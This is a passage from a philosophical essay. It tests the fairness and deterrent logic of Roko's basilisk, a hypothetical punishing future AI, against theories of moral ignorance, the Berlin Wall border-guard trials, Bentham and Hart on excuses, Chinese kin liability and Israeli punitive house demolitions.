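Her argument is more persuasive given the lord's daily experience. He hears parents beg him not to sell their children. He already agrees that slavery is terrible for the slave, and he would think it wrong to enslave his neighbour's son. He doesn't need to be a moral genius to ask why the slave's son is different. If he has learned not to dwell on the question because the answer might mean giving up his household, he looks less like Ed and more like a walker who keeps his eyes on the ground at every fence.

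Rosen could reply that the lord may not realise he is avoiding the question, in which case he has still not knowingly done wrong. Moody-Adams and several later philosophers deny that blame requires knowingly doing wrong. William FitzPatrick argues that someone may be to blame for ignorance that comes from a vice such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity, even if he never noticed its influence. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* extends this kind of explanation to ignorance that a whole society shares, and ancient slaveholders are among its examples.

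Benson accepts that moral ignorance is culpable more often than people admit, but he argues that it isn't always a choice. Aristotle examined slavery even though he had every incentive not to. He knew of objections and disagreed with the usual Greek defences, but concluded that some slavery was natural and therefore acceptable. He was badly wrong, but it is hard to say that he refused to consider whether slavery was wrong. Benson's other example is a Greek slave who was raised to think of himself as another man's equipment and so largely accepts slavery. A desire to protect his own privileges can hardly explain his ignorance. Benson thinks it would be unfair to expect him to work out that slavery was wrong, even if he could have in principle.

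The slave's case is convincing, but it does little to excuse the lord, who profited from what he failed to see. Aristotle's social position is closer to the lord's, but Aristotle knew that slavery was open to question, and the lord in Rosen's story does not. Whether Moody-Adams is right about the lord therefore depends on why the lord never questioned slavery. Rosen stipulates the reason, but historians would find it very hard to establish for any real slaveholder.

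### Knowing what one is doing

Harman thinks the lord may be to blame even if he had no hidden motive and reflected as carefully as anyone could ask. She and Rosen agree that Anne is blameless but disagree about why. Rosen excuses Anne because she blamelessly holds a false belief that would make her act permissible if it were true. Harman excuses her because she has no idea that she is poisoning Bill or even putting him at risk, and so knows nothing that could make her blameworthy. The lord does know that he is enslaving someone, and Harman holds that this knowledge is enough for blame, whether or not he also knows that enslaving people is wrong.

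To explain why, Harman draws on Nomy Arpaly's theory that people are blameworthy when they act from too little concern for what matters morally. A lord who sees a slave's misery but doesn't see it as a reason to free him cares too little about the slave. His belief that slavery is permissible is a further sign of this lack of concern, so it cannot excuse him. Harman suggests that people have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do, and that they may fail in this duty even when they think carefully.

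She supports her view with cases in which Rosen's conclusion seems hard to accept. In one, a man from a Mafia family kills a shopkeeper who will not pay for protection. Rosen would have to excuse him because, although he knows that others disagree with his family's code, he has considered the matter honestly and sincerely believes that he owes nothing to outsiders.

Harman admits that on her view people can be unlucky in their characters. The lord might have been a better man if he had grown up somewhere else, but she would still blame him. She also says that her only argument for her view is that it gives the right verdict on cases like the Mafia killer's. Rosen can reject those verdicts, and he has already shown that he is willing to reject many ordinary judgements of blame. Their deeper disagreement is over whether blame depends on what one could fairly have expected of the lord, as Rosen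 thinks, or on how much he cared about the people he harmed, as Harman thinks.

### Williams and Fricker on the distant past

Bernard Williams gave another reason for not condemning the lord, which he called the relativism of distance. He thought that words such as "good" and "wrong" lose their point when people apply them to a way of life too remote from their own. Miranda Fricker (2010) reconstructs and criticises his position in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*. Williams called a confrontation between two moral outlooks real if a group of people could adopt the other outlook in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality, and notional if they could not. Nobody today could live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, so our confrontation with them is notional, and Williams thought it inappropriate to appraise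 them morally. He made an exception for justice, since one can call a whole society unjust without asking whether anyone was to blame.

Fricker objects that this test does not draw the line where Williams wanted it. He was willing to judge the Victorians, but a group of people today could not sincerely adopt the Victorian view of women either. He also thought that people could judge every living culture, although some present-day ways of life are just as impossible for an outsider to adopt. More fundamentally, she sees no reason why people who cannot live by a moral code should be unable to judge it. D. M. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by interpreting his term "outlook" differently, and thinks these problems can be overcome on that interpretation.

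Rosen anticipated that readers might excuse his lord only because Sumer is so far away, so he considered closer cases. If explorers found a traditional slaveholding society today whose members had never heard an argument against slavery, he thinks its slaveholders would have the same excuse. He also describes an American father in about 1952 who saves to send his sons to college but not his daughters, because everyone he respects thinks this is normal. Rosen excuses him too, although his daughters could easily be alive to resent him. If Rosen is right about these cases, the lord's ignorance excuses him, and distance matters only because people far away in time are more likely to be ignorant of what we know.

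Fricker agrees that ignorance can excuse the lord, but only if it is due to his place in history or culture. In her example, a schoolmaster a few decades ago regularly canes boys because nearly everyone believes it is good discipline. He takes no pleasure in it and is not deceiving himself. Fricker thinks what he does is bad but would not blame him, because one can fairly hold people only to the moral thinking that was routine in their time. She would blame a teacher today who caned boys because he was too obtuse to see what his colleagues saw, whereas Rosen would excuse him if he had thought about it conscientiously. Fricker would also blame an earlier schoolmaster who privately realised that caning was brutal and carried on, though perhaps not very much if he risked losing his job by stopping.

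She proposes that when blame is inappropriate, another kind of criticism may still apply, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment. Suppose that a few years later more and more people are objecting to the cane, but the schoolmaster complacently ignores the change. He isn't to blame, because the new view is not yet routine, but he has shown a failure of imagination. People can feel disappointed in him, and he may feel disappointed in himself when he looks back.

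Disappointment is apt only if the better idea was nearly within reach. It therefore suits a slaveholder in a society where people had begun to argue about abolition, but not Rosen's lord, who lived where nobody had raised the question. Fricker can still call what he did bad, but it is hard to see how her account leaves room to criticize the man himself.

### Two studies of blame

*The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments* reports two psychology experiments in which participants judged wrongs committed at various times, from the Middle Ages to the present. The longer ago a wrong took place, the less they blamed the wrongdoer and the less willing they were to apply their own moral standards. This effect was weaker for very harmful acts such as sexual assault. The second experiment found the same pattern, which depended partly on what participants thought a person of that period could have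 known.

These results fit Rosen and Fricker better than Williams, since participants seem to have excused people partly for their ignorance and not only for their remoteness. But knowledge explained only part of the effect in *The Temporal Discounting of Moral Judgments*. The results for very harmful acts also suggest that many people would not excuse a slaveholder much for having lived long ago. Perhaps they think anyone in any century could see that such acts are wrong.

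*The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance* reports some evidence for that suspicion. The researchers tested whether people blame a wrongdoer less when he did not know he was acting wrongly. In the condition closest to the lord's case, the wrongdoer had met his obligations to think and inquire, but his evidence about morality was biased. Among participants who accepted both facts, ignorance seemed to reduce blame by a moderate to large amount. This is weak support for Rosen, because only a third of participants accepted both and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The researchers concluded that many people are reluctant to believe that a conscientious person could be unable to discover a moral truth. Someone who blames the lord may therefore agree with Rosen's principle but doubt that the lord could have been as innocent as Rosen says.

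### A duty that almost nobody accepted

Roko's AI would judge people by a standard that almost nobody accepted in 2010, that anyone who knew about existential risks had to give all her disposable income to reduce them. Suppose a woman has read the arguments and believes that a benevolent AI would save millions of lives and that her money would hasten it. Like the lord, she knows the facts but rejects the standard. She keeps most of the money because she sincerely thinks that nobody has a duty to give so much.

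She also has a defence that the lord lacks. Slavery was wrong, but nobody has shown that her duty exists. If it does not, she did nothing wrong and needs no excuse. The standard would not become correct because a powerful AI later adopted it. Fricker notes that moral views can get worse over time as well as better. The views about moral ignorance become relevant only if we assume that the AI is right about the duty.

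On Rosen's view, the woman is blameless if she considered the arguments honestly. A friend who was convinced she ought to give everything but bought a new car instead would be a better candidate for blame. Roko's AI would target people like the friend because a threat could influence them, whereas Rosen would blame them, if they had no other excuse, because they knowingly failed to do what they believed they should.

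A half-persuaded donor is harder to judge. Like Alice with her spoon, she realises that she may be about to do something terrible, so she cannot rely on a firm belief that she is doing nothing wrong. But Alice could have left the powder out of the coffee. Harman allows that an uncertain person may be blameless if she is not sure that any of her options is permissible. A mother who worries that it is wrong to keep her savings may worry just as much that it is wrong to give away money her children need.

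Fricker would also excuse the woman who rejected the duty, since it was not part of routine moral thinking in 2010. The duty was more familiar on LessWrong, and Fricker leaves open whether such a subculture can set the standard for its members. She would agree with Rosen that the friend who accepted the duty has to answer for ignoring it. Others might deserve disappointment, since the philosopher Peter Singer had argued in 1972 that people in rich countries should give away far more of their income to prevent deaths abroad. But Fricker offers disappointment as an alternative to blame, so it could hardly justify punishing anyone.

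Part of Williams's view seems to protect the donors as well, since a superintelligence might be no more able to live like an office worker of 2010 than we are to live like a samurai. But another of his reasons for not judging the past, that we cannot affect it, would not apply if Roko's AI could punish a donor or her reconstruction, because the AI would have to decide what to do with her.

Moody-Adams would want to know why the woman rejected the duty, since rejecting it saved her a great deal of money. That is some reason for suspicion, but affected ignorance also requires that she could easily have learned the truth if she had been willing to. She read the arguments, and thoughtful people with nothing to lose rejected them too. The charge of affected ignorance would better fit a man who stopped reading when he realised how much the conclusion might cost him.

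Harman's view is the least favourable to the woman. If she has a duty to give, it is presumably because her money could save people who would otherwise die. She knew this and kept the money, so her belief that giving was optional does not excuse her. But Harman does excuse a false moral belief that results from a blameless mistake about the facts. Someone who had heard of existential risks but doubted that a benevolent AI would ever exist, or that her donation would hasten it, could have this excuse. Roko's rule would still punish her, because it depends only on whether she knew about the risks. To blame donors fairly on Harman's view, the AI would have to find out what each had believed about the AI and the effect of her own money.

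## A border killing tried under later law

Unlike Rosen's slaveholding lord, whose society had no rule against what he did, a young East German border guard lived under a criminal code that forbade killing, but his officers ordered him to kill. After the state collapsed, judges had to decide whether the code or the orders had been the law. If the orders had been the law, the judges would be punishing him under a rule made after the act, as Roko's AI would do to the donors.

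### The swimmer and the men who gave the orders

Between 1949 and 1961, about two and a half million people left East Germany for West Germany. To stop others from leaving, the East German government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 and fortified the border with mines and guns that fired automatically. Prosecutors later put the number of people killed there at 264, while a group called the 13 August Working Party counted 938.

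On the night of 14 February 1972, Manfred Weylandt, aged 29, tried to swim out of East Berlin. Two guards shouted to him and fired warning shots, then went on firing. A bullet hit him in the head and he drowned. The guards received a decoration and a bonus of 150 marks. Officials told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself and that they had already buried his ashes.

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001) identifies one of the guards only by his initials. He was 20 and had enlisted for three years at the urging of his father, a career officer. In 1993 a Berlin court convicted him of intentional homicide and gave him a suspended sentence of one year and ten months.

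The Strasbourg court decided the case of three East German leaders, *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), on the same day. Heinz Kessler had been minister of defence, Fritz Streletz his deputy, and Egon Krenz the country's leader from October to December 1989. All three had sat on the National Defence Council, whose decisions formed the basis of the orders to the guards. German courts held them responsible for killings that other men had carried out, and sentenced them to between five and a half and seven and a half years in prison.

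The leaders were also several links away from the deaths. In Krenz's case, the Berlin court traced the chain from meetings he had attended, through the army's commanders, to the guards who fired. Each of these people could have refused. On Hart and Honoré's principle, a guard's free choice to shoot might have broken the chain, but the leaders knew that the guards would obey. Their distance from the killings did not excuse them, because they had set up the chain to produce this result.

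### What the ban forbids

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans retroactive punishment. A court may not convict anyone for an act or omission that was not a crime under national or international law at the time, or impose a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. Governments may not suspend this ban even in wartime, when they may suspend some of the Convention's other guarantees.

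The ban also limits how courts interpret existing law. The Strasbourg court has long held that a person must be able to find the law and work out from it, with the help of earlier court decisions if necessary, what would make him liable. Judges may still settle doubtful points as cases come up, provided that people could reasonably have foreseen the result. Without this limit, a court could evade the ban by giving an old statute a new meaning.

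Germany's constitution contains a similar ban. When the Federal Constitutional Court rejected appeals by the guard and two of the leaders in 1996, it explained that the ban lets citizens arrange their conduct to avoid committing a crime. The residents who watered their lawns in May could not have done this if the council made its rule in June.

### "We obeyed the law of our state"

The defendants argued that German judges had done to them what the council did to the residents. East German law allowed guards to shoot to prevent a serious crime, and it classed some illegal border crossings as serious crimes. Nobody in East Germany had prosecuted the defendants, and no East German court had read the law as the judges of reunified Germany did. The leaders added that their state could not have survived without the border regime. Krenz said he had never attended a meeting where anyone gave an express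 order to shoot.

Of the German courts, the Constitutional Court came closest to admitting an exception to the ban. It relied on the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who argued after the Nazi period that a statute must give way when it conflicts intolerably with justice. On this view, the ban protects people's trust in laws made by a democratic legislature, but not their trust in a state that forbids murder by statute while excusing and encouraging killings at its border. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held instead that East German law, read correctly, had never permitted the killings.

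The European Court of Human Rights declined to choose between these approaches, but its reasoning was closer to the second. It denied that the rule was new, since East Germany's criminal code already punished murder with ten years to life and, since 1968, had barred anyone who violated human rights from using a statute or an order as a defence. The firearms laws also required guards to spare life where possible and to give first aid to the wounded. When guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt on a ladder at the Wall in 1984, he received no first aid and had bled to death by the time he reached a hospital two hours later. The court concluded that the leaders had replaced the published law with a practice that could not be called law.

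The court's reasoning is weak where it says that none of the fugitives had committed a serious crime as the code defined it. Under the version of the code in force from 1979, a crossing was serious if people committed it jointly, and Chris Gueffroy was climbing the Wall with another man when a guard shot him dead in February 1989. The court did not explain why the definition excluded such attempts. Its conclusion can still hold without this step, because guards had a duty to spare life even when they were entitled to shoot.

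Judge Egils Levits agreed with the result but wrote that East German courts would never have reached it from the same texts, and that the human rights in the country's constitution were largely propaganda. He still thought that a democratic state could interpret laws, even those of a former dictatorship, only in a democratic way. If he is right, the convictions applied an old rule with a new effective meaning, which makes them look more retroactive than the court's account suggests.

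The leaders lost partly because of their own hypocrisy. Judge Boštjan Zupančič pointed out that they had wanted their country to look lawful from outside, so they never enacted a statute granting impunity. If they had, he thought, the case would have been different, and the court would probably have had to rely on the clause of Article 7 that allows punishment for acts that were criminal under general principles of law recognised by civilised nations.

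### What the guard could have foreseen

The leaders said they could not have foreseen a trial. The court gave this argument little weight because the leaders had created the gap between law and practice themselves, and men of their rank knew both the constitution and the foreign criticism of the border. All seventeen judges found that the convictions did not breach the ban on retroactive punishment.

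The guard's case was harder because he had not designed the border regime, had gone through political indoctrination, and faced a military investigation if a fugitive got across. The court still held that he should have known the shooting was unlawful. The constitution and the criminal code were not obscure, and he had volunteered for the army knowing it might post him to the border. The court also accepted the German judges' view that even an indoctrinated person would have recognised sustained fire at an unarmed swimmer as a dreadful act.

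He also had some control. The Berlin court found that he could have aimed into the water without fear of punishment, because nobody could have traced the bullets' exact path under the surface.

Three judges dissented. Ireneu Cabral Barreto thought the court should ask what a normal person in the guard's time and place could have foreseen. In his view, no earlier case could have guided the guard, and it was easy to guess what an East German lawyer would have told him. The guard could, however, foresee trouble if he did not shoot. Matti Pellonpää, whose dissent the legal database Lexploria reproduces, added that the guard, unlike the leaders, was not responsible for the contradiction between the law and the practice. Zupančič, who had voted against the leaders, joined Pellonpää in voting for the guard.

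Nicolas Bratza, the British judge, voted with the majority after some hesitation. He accepted that the guard could hardly have foreseen being prosecuted for homicide, but thought Article 7 required only that the guard could have foreseen that he was committing homicide.

Bratza's distinction also separates fairness from deterrence. A man who knows he is committing a crime has had fair warning, even if he is sure he will escape punishment. But the threat of punishment can restrain him only if he thinks someone may carry it out. In 1972 the guard had good reason to expect a medal. His conviction may therefore have been fair even though the prospect of it could not have saved Weylandt.

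By contrast, a donor who took Roko's argument seriously in 2010 might have feared punishment, but she could not have found a law that made it an offence to keep her money. The closest offence in East Germany's code was failing to help when a life was in danger. It applied only to someone at the scene who could help without serious risk to herself and without breaching other important obligations, so it would have covered a passer-by who ignored a drowning child but not an office worker who gave nothing to research on existential risks. Roko's AI could use the Strasbourg court's defence of the convictions only if it could point to a rule that already covered the donors.

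### Why a late rule cannot deter

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, considered the question in terms of deterrence. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he held that all punishment is an evil, which a state may inflict only to prevent a greater one. He therefore ruled out punishment where no harm was done, where it cannot prevent the harm, where it would do more harm than it prevents, or where something milder would work. Retroactive punishment falls into the second category.

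Suppose a person would gain *b* from an act, the punishment would cause her suffering *s*, and she believes when she decides that the punishment will follow with probability *p*. The threat gives her enough reason to refrain only if *p* × *s* is greater than *b*. If nobody has made the rule and she has no reason to expect it, *p* is zero, and so is *p* × *s*, however terrible the punishment is. Making the punishment worse fifty years later does not help, because *p* is her estimate at the time she decides.

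Roko's argument avoids this result only if people could predict the AI's policy before it existed, an assumption to which a later section returns.

### Bentham's list and Göschl

Bentham listed six cases in which punishment must be useless. Each can be tested against the case of Anna Maria Göschl, who gave birth to Hitler's great-grandfather in 1807.

*The rule came after the act.* Bentham meant both a legislature that passes a law too late and a judge who imposes a punishment that no law provided for. The East German leaders accused their judges of roughly the second. Göschl's case fits completely, because nobody could have made a rule against bearing Hitler's ancestors until people knew who Hitler was, and she had been dead for seventy-eight years when he became chancellor.

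*The person had no notice of the rule.* Bentham thought a state must do whatever is needed to tell people which acts could be punished. Suppose that in 1800 an official in Vienna had foreseen Hitler, drafted a decree against bearing his ancestors, and left it in a drawer. The rule would have come before the birth, but it could no more have influenced Göschl than a rule made in 1946 could. Roko's exemption for people who had never heard of existential risks follows the same reasoning.

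*The person did not know that the rule applied to her act.* Now suppose that the parish priest read the decree aloud every Sunday, so Göschl knows that it forbids women to bear a child whose descendant will murder millions. She cannot tell whether her next child falls under it. Bentham called this unconsciousness, meaning that a person knows what she is doing but not the circumstances that make it harmful.

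The decree might still have had some effect, since a frightened woman could have avoided all risk by having no children. But if Göschl had thought the chance of such a descendant was one in a hundred million, the penalty would have had to be a hundred million times as bad for her as giving up a child to outweigh her wish for one. A penalty that severe would have deterred her neighbours equally well, so preventing one birth this way would have caused the village to die out.

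*No threat could have influenced a person in her condition.* Bentham's examples are infants, the insane and the very drunk. Göschl was at least forty, and nothing suggests that she was insane, so this case does not cover her. It does cover her newborn son, Johann Nepomuk, who was as necessary to Hitler's existence as she was. Göschl's being dead now makes no difference, because the question is whether a threat could have influenced her while she was alive.

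A threat fails to deter someone who expects refraining to bring something they fear at least as much, such as a natural danger or violence from someone else. Göschl may have been in this position if her husband would have beaten her for refusing him, but nobody knows whether he would have. The border guard could have made the same plea if a fugitive's escape would have meant something worse for him than a conviction for homicide. The Berlin court's finding about shooting into the water weakens that plea, because it means he could have disobeyed without being caught.

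*Her body was not under her control.* Bentham's example is a man whose hand someone else pushes against an object. Stross's phrase about refraining from giving birth fits this case better than he may have intended. On 19 March 1807 Göschl was in labour, and she could not have chosen to stop it. Any choice she had came the previous summer, so a rule against giving birth would have had to influence her then.

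Bentham would rule out punishment on any one of these grounds, and the first three clearly apply to Göschl. He would not need to ask whether she deserved it. Since the threat of punishment could have achieved nothing, punishing her would only have added her suffering to the harm Hitler caused.

### Hart's reply to Bentham

H. L. A. Hart, the co-author of *Causation in the Law*, thought that Bentham's argument proved much less than Bentham claimed. Hart agreed that punishment has to do some good. Gardner, in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, describes this as the simple thought that runs through Hart's book. But Hart denied that Bentham had explained why the law should accept excuses.

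In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* (1958), Hart wrote that advanced legal systems make punishment for serious crimes depend on a person's state of mind. They usually excuse someone who was unconscious or who was mistaken about what she was doing. Bentham explained this by saying that a threat cannot influence such people. Hart replied that this shows at most that threatening them is pointless, since punishing them might still deter other people, according to the lecture notes for *Philosophy of Law Spring 2019* (2019), a course at Pomona College.

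It could do so, for example, by discouraging people from faking excuses. Hart suggested that some offenders risk committing a crime because they hope to pass it off as an accident or a mistake if caught. If the courts accepted no excuses, they would lose that hope.

Suppose every year ten travellers pick up the wrong suitcase at a railway station by honest mistake, and two hundred thieves take one on purpose, ready to say it looked like their own. No threat can deter the honest travellers, because they believe the suitcases are theirs, so Bentham would excuse them. But if the court convicts everyone found with someone else's suitcase, most of the thieves may give up. A utilitarian then has to compare the suffering of ten innocent people with the losses of perhaps 150 others whose suitcases would otherwise be stolen, and may conclude that the court should convict the innocent too.

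The rule might also make honest travellers more careful, since more of them will read the label before they walk off if they know that a mistake will not excuse them. Bentham's argument deals only with a traveller who has already made her mistake, but a strict rule can influence her before she makes it.

Bentham could reply that convicting the innocent frightens everybody, and that the calculation should include this fear. A person who might go to prison for an honest mistake has reason to worry every time she takes a train. He could also say that juries would refuse to convict people whom they believed. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how the harms and benefits add up, so they cannot show that punishing someone with an excuse *must* be useless.

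Hart thought courts should keep excuses, but he wanted to show that usefulness was the wrong basis for them. According to *Philosophy 34*, another page of lecture notes from Pomona College, he defended them because a society may fairly enforce its laws only against people who had a chance to avoid punishment. Excuses also protect freedom, because people can plan their lives if they know that only their voluntary acts will expose them to punishment. The thief had a fair chance to avoid punishment, but the honest traveller may not have.

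Göschl never had that opportunity, so Hart would excuse her because punishing her would be unfair. But Roko's AI has set fairness aside. If Hart's criticism of Bentham applied to her case, the AI might have a reason to punish her in order to influence others.

### An excuse that nobody can fake

Hart's criticism applies only if someone could exploit the excuse. A court that excused everyone who died before anyone had thought of the rule would not encourage theft or murder, because no living defendant could claim to have died before then. In the railway example, there would be ten honest travellers and no thieves, so convicting the travellers would not protect anyone's luggage.

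Punishing Göschl also could not make anyone more careful in a useful way. People alive now know as little about their own great-great-grandchildren as she did about hers. If they learned of her punishment, some might decide not to have children, but those who still had children could not use the lesson to avoid having a murderous descendant. The next section discusses the separate problem of threats that work through love for one's relatives.

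Punishing people who had no way to comply, such as Göschl, does not give a living donor more reason to pay. The punisher might hope to appear ruthless, since she may think that if it tortures even Göschl, it will certainly torture her. But her reason to pay depends on the difference between what will happen to her if she pays and if she doesn't, and Göschl's punishment does not increase that difference. It may even reduce it, since a donor who sees the innocent suffer may suspect that paying will not protect her either.

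This reasoning depends on Göschl having died before she could know of the rule. Excusing people merely because they are dead when the punisher arrives would be much riskier. In 1661 Oliver Cromwell's enemies dug up his body and hanged it, more than two years after his death, for his part in the execution of King Charles I. Anyone planning to kill a king could see from this that death would not put him beyond reach. A donor aged seventy in 2010 could be confident of dying before 2060, so the AI's threat would mean nothing to her if it excused all the dead. Roko's argument therefore requires the AI to reconstruct people like her, but it does not similarly require reconstructing Göschl.

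Hart's point still applies to living people whose excuses others could fake. A man who read Roko's post in 2010 can later claim that he never saw it, that he had never heard of existential risks, that he thought the AI was impossible, or that he had no money to spare. Some people who say these things will be telling the truth. A punisher that cannot tell them from the liars may judge it better to ignore all such pleas. It would then also punish people who really knew nothing, whom Roko's exemption for the ignorant was meant to protect.

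The border guard's plea is also hard to disprove, since any soldier who shoots an unarmed civilian can say he believed his orders were lawful. Someone who cared only about deterrence would have a reason to reject the plea even when it was sincere, because future guards might plan to use the same excuse. The Strasbourg judges instead asked what this guard should have known.

Some living people have excuses that cannot be faked. Someone who was three years old in 2010 can prove her age with a birth certificate, and a punisher can excuse her as safely as it can excuse Göschl. For the others, much depends on how well the punisher can detect lies. Hart was writing about human courts, which have to guess what a defendant knew. Roko's AI can supposedly reconstruct a dead person's mind in enough detail to punish her, so it could presumably also check whether she ever read the post. It would then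 not need to punish ignorant people to catch those who feigned ignorance.

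## Parents and grandparents punished for an offender's crime

Bentham asked whether a threat could influence the person who would suffer the punishment. A ruler may also hurt someone to influence a person who loves her. Chinese rulers did this for more than two thousand years by killing, enslaving or exiling the relatives of rebels. Some of those relatives might have been able to stop the rebellion, but others were babies who could have done nothing to prevent it.

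### The relatives of Chinese rebels

A statute of 186 BC, early in the Han dynasty, ordered officials to cut rebels in two at the waist and to behead their parents, wives, children, brothers and sisters, whatever their age. The legal historian Geoffrey MacCormack, in *On the Pre-Tang Development of the Law of ‘Treason’*, infers from a later official history that "parents" included the rebel's paternal grandparents. The statute condemned even a rebel's baby daughter, who knew as little about his plot as Göschl knew about Hitler, and had as little control over it.

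Later dynasties narrowed the rule. From 255 a daughter who had married before the crime no longer shared her father's liability, and from 325 the law enslaved a rebel's female relatives instead of killing them. The Tang code of 653, the earliest Chinese code to survive whole, set these penalties for plotting rebellion:

| Person | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The plotters | Beheading |
| Father; sons aged 16 or over | Strangling |
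| Mother, wives, concubines, unmarried daughters, sons under 16, paternal grandfather, grandsons in the male line, brothers, unmarried sisters | Enslavement |
| Father's brothers; brothers' sons | Exile about 1,000 miles away |

Strangling counted as milder than beheading because it left the body whole for the next world. The code exempted relatives with serious disabilities, men aged 80 or over, and women aged 60 or over.

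For this purpose "grandfather" included the great-grandfather and the great-great-grandfather. MacCormack thinks that women of those generations were not liable. The Tang code therefore came close to the punishment that Stross thought absurd, though it can rarely have applied to a living person. Even if every man in the line had a son at sixteen, a rebel's great-great-grandfather would be 64 years older than him, and so exempt at 80 unless the rebel was under sixteen. A great-great-grandmother would almost always have passed 60 by the time the rebel was born.

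The punishment's popular name, the extermination of the "nine kindred", suggests a wider reach. The nine kindred are read either as nine generations of the male line, from the offender's great-great-grandfather to his great-great-grandson, or as groups of relatives on the father's, mother's and wife's sides. The nine generations mattered for mourning. A Library of Congress catalogue record for a translation of *The Great Ming Code* lists a chart of mourning duties towards "the Relatives of Nine Generations". But people could owe mourning to a relative without being liable for his crimes, and the Tang code had its own, shorter list of liable relatives. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) extended the death penalty to grandfathers, uncles and nephews, and China abolished the punishment only in 1905.

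Emperors often departed from the written law. Han emperors settled each case of rebellion by edict, and might spare relatives whom the statute condemned or kill others whom it did not mention. In 481 officials of the Northern Wei dynasty proposed to exterminate the family of Fa Xiu, a Buddhist monk who had plotted rebellion, but the emperor granted some clemency. In 1402 the scholar Fang Xiaoru refused to write a proclamation for a prince who had just seized the throne. By the traditional account, the new emperor threatened to exterminate Fang's nine kindred, Fang replied that he would refuse even if it were ten, and the emperor went far beyond the law by killing Fang's students and friends as the tenth.

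MacCormack explains that the Tang legislators graded relatives' penalties mainly by perceived guilt, which they thought diminished as kinship became more distant. They therefore did not see the relatives simply as innocent people whom it was useful to threaten. Wallace Johnson, the code's translator, takes the harsher view in *Limitations on Legal Privilege in The Tang Code* that the state punished otherwise innocent people only because they were related to a criminal. On his view, the relatives did not deserve punishment, so anyone defending the penalties would have to show that they did some good.

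Nazi Germany punished relatives too, under the name *Sippenhaft*, or kin liability. After Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb failed to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, the Gestapo arrested relatives of the conspirators, including Stauffenberg's mother and his pregnant wife. Many of the conspirators' children were put in a home under new surnames. A firing squad had already shot Stauffenberg, so these arrests could influence only other people, such as officers considering turning against Hitler.

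### How a hostage works

A kidnapper who seizes a child usually wants her parents' money, and he uses her because they love her. A ruler who threatens a potential rebel's family uses them in the same way. The threat works only if the potential rebel knows of it, cares about the family, and has not yet rebelled.

Suppose a man would gain *b* by rebelling, but the emperor threatens to punish his mother if he does. The punishment would make her suffer by an amount *s*, and the man gives her suffering *w* times the weight of his own. He believes there is a probability *p* that the emperor will carry out the threat if he rebels, and he is sure that she will be safe if he does not. Leaving aside any punishment of the man himself, the threat gives him enough reason to stay loyal only if *p* × *w* × *s* is greater than *b*. The strength of the threat does not depend on whether his mother knows about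 the rebellion or could stop it.

Bentham's six cases of useless punishment therefore have to be applied to the son. The threat fails if he has never heard of the rule or is too drunk to think about it, but it makes no difference whether his mother has heard of it. Similarly, no threat can deter a baby, but a threat to punish her can still deter her father.

The threat is useless against someone who does not care about the relative, and it may encourage someone who hates him. MacCormack mentions a nobleman's son who plotted rebellion in 154 BC to incriminate his own father. For that son *w* was below zero, and his father's punishment was part of his reason for plotting. Fang, by contrast, knew of the threat and may well have loved his family, but he thought it more important not to serve a usurper.

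A hostage is useful only while the other person still has a choice. The Tang code sometimes preserved that choice after a plot had begun. If plotters against the throne had found no followers, their close relatives faced exile instead of death or slavery, so a man who had not yet recruited anyone could still spare his family death or slavery by stopping. In cases of "great sedition", meaning an attack on the imperial family's temples, tombs or palaces, only the plotters were strangled if they were caught before they had begun the attack. Once they had begun, they could no longer save their relatives, and killing the relatives could influence only people who might plot in future.

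Some reasons for targeting an offender's relatives depend on what those relatives can do. A frightened father may lock up his son's weapons or report him to the police. A ruler may kill a rebel's grown sons because they might avenge him. These reasons do not apply to a newborn baby or a woman who died long ago, so evidence that threatening families works is not always evidence that it works when the relatives cannot act.

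### House demolitions in the second intifada

The main quantitative evidence comes from the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. The Israeli army demolished or sealed the homes of Palestinians it held responsible for attacks on Israelis, including people it only suspected. A suicide bomber was already dead, so the loss fell on the family. The army hoped that concern for their families would deter potential bombers who did not fear for their own lives.

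Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested whether this worked. They obtained records of 628 of these punitive demolitions from B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation. The houses had 4,073 residents. The researchers also had the home towns of 150 people who carried out or attempted suicide attacks between late 2000 and the end of 2005. For each of sixteen districts, they examined whether more demolitions in one month were followed by fewer attackers from that district in the next.

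The researchers compared each district with itself over time rather than with other districts, because the most violent districts had more attackers and therefore more demolitions. They used a Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events, and allowed for changes in violence from year to year. Each extra demolition was associated with about 6 per cent fewer attackers from the district in the following month. An increase of one standard deviation, or about two houses, was associated with 11.7 per cent fewer. The estimate shrank somewhat when they also allowed for curfews and Palestinians killed by Israeli forces, but remained statistically significant.

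The effect is small in absolute terms. The average district produced about one attacker every seven months, so at that rate the army would have had to demolish roughly 115 houses, home to more than 700 people, to prevent one attack in the following month. Fewer demolitions would have been enough in the most violent districts.

The army also carried out precautionary demolitions, choosing houses for where they stood and not for anything the residents had done, for example to clear the land along Gaza's border with Egypt. An increase of one standard deviation in these demolitions, or about eight houses, was associated with 48.7 per cent more attackers. This result is less secure because it covers only 2004 and 2005, and it was statistically significant only in the analysis by district and only when the researchers left out Rafah, the border town where the army destroyed 619 houses in 2004.

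We would expect this contrast if families serve as hostages. A man has a reason to stay out of the fighting if doing so will save his family's home. If the army will demolish the house anyway because it is too near the border, he has no such reason, and he may want revenge. Benmelech and colleagues call punitive demolitions "selective" because they target known offenders. The word is a strange one for the family, since most of the people who lose their home may have done nothing. B'Tselem called its 2004 report on the policy *Through No Fault of Their Own*.

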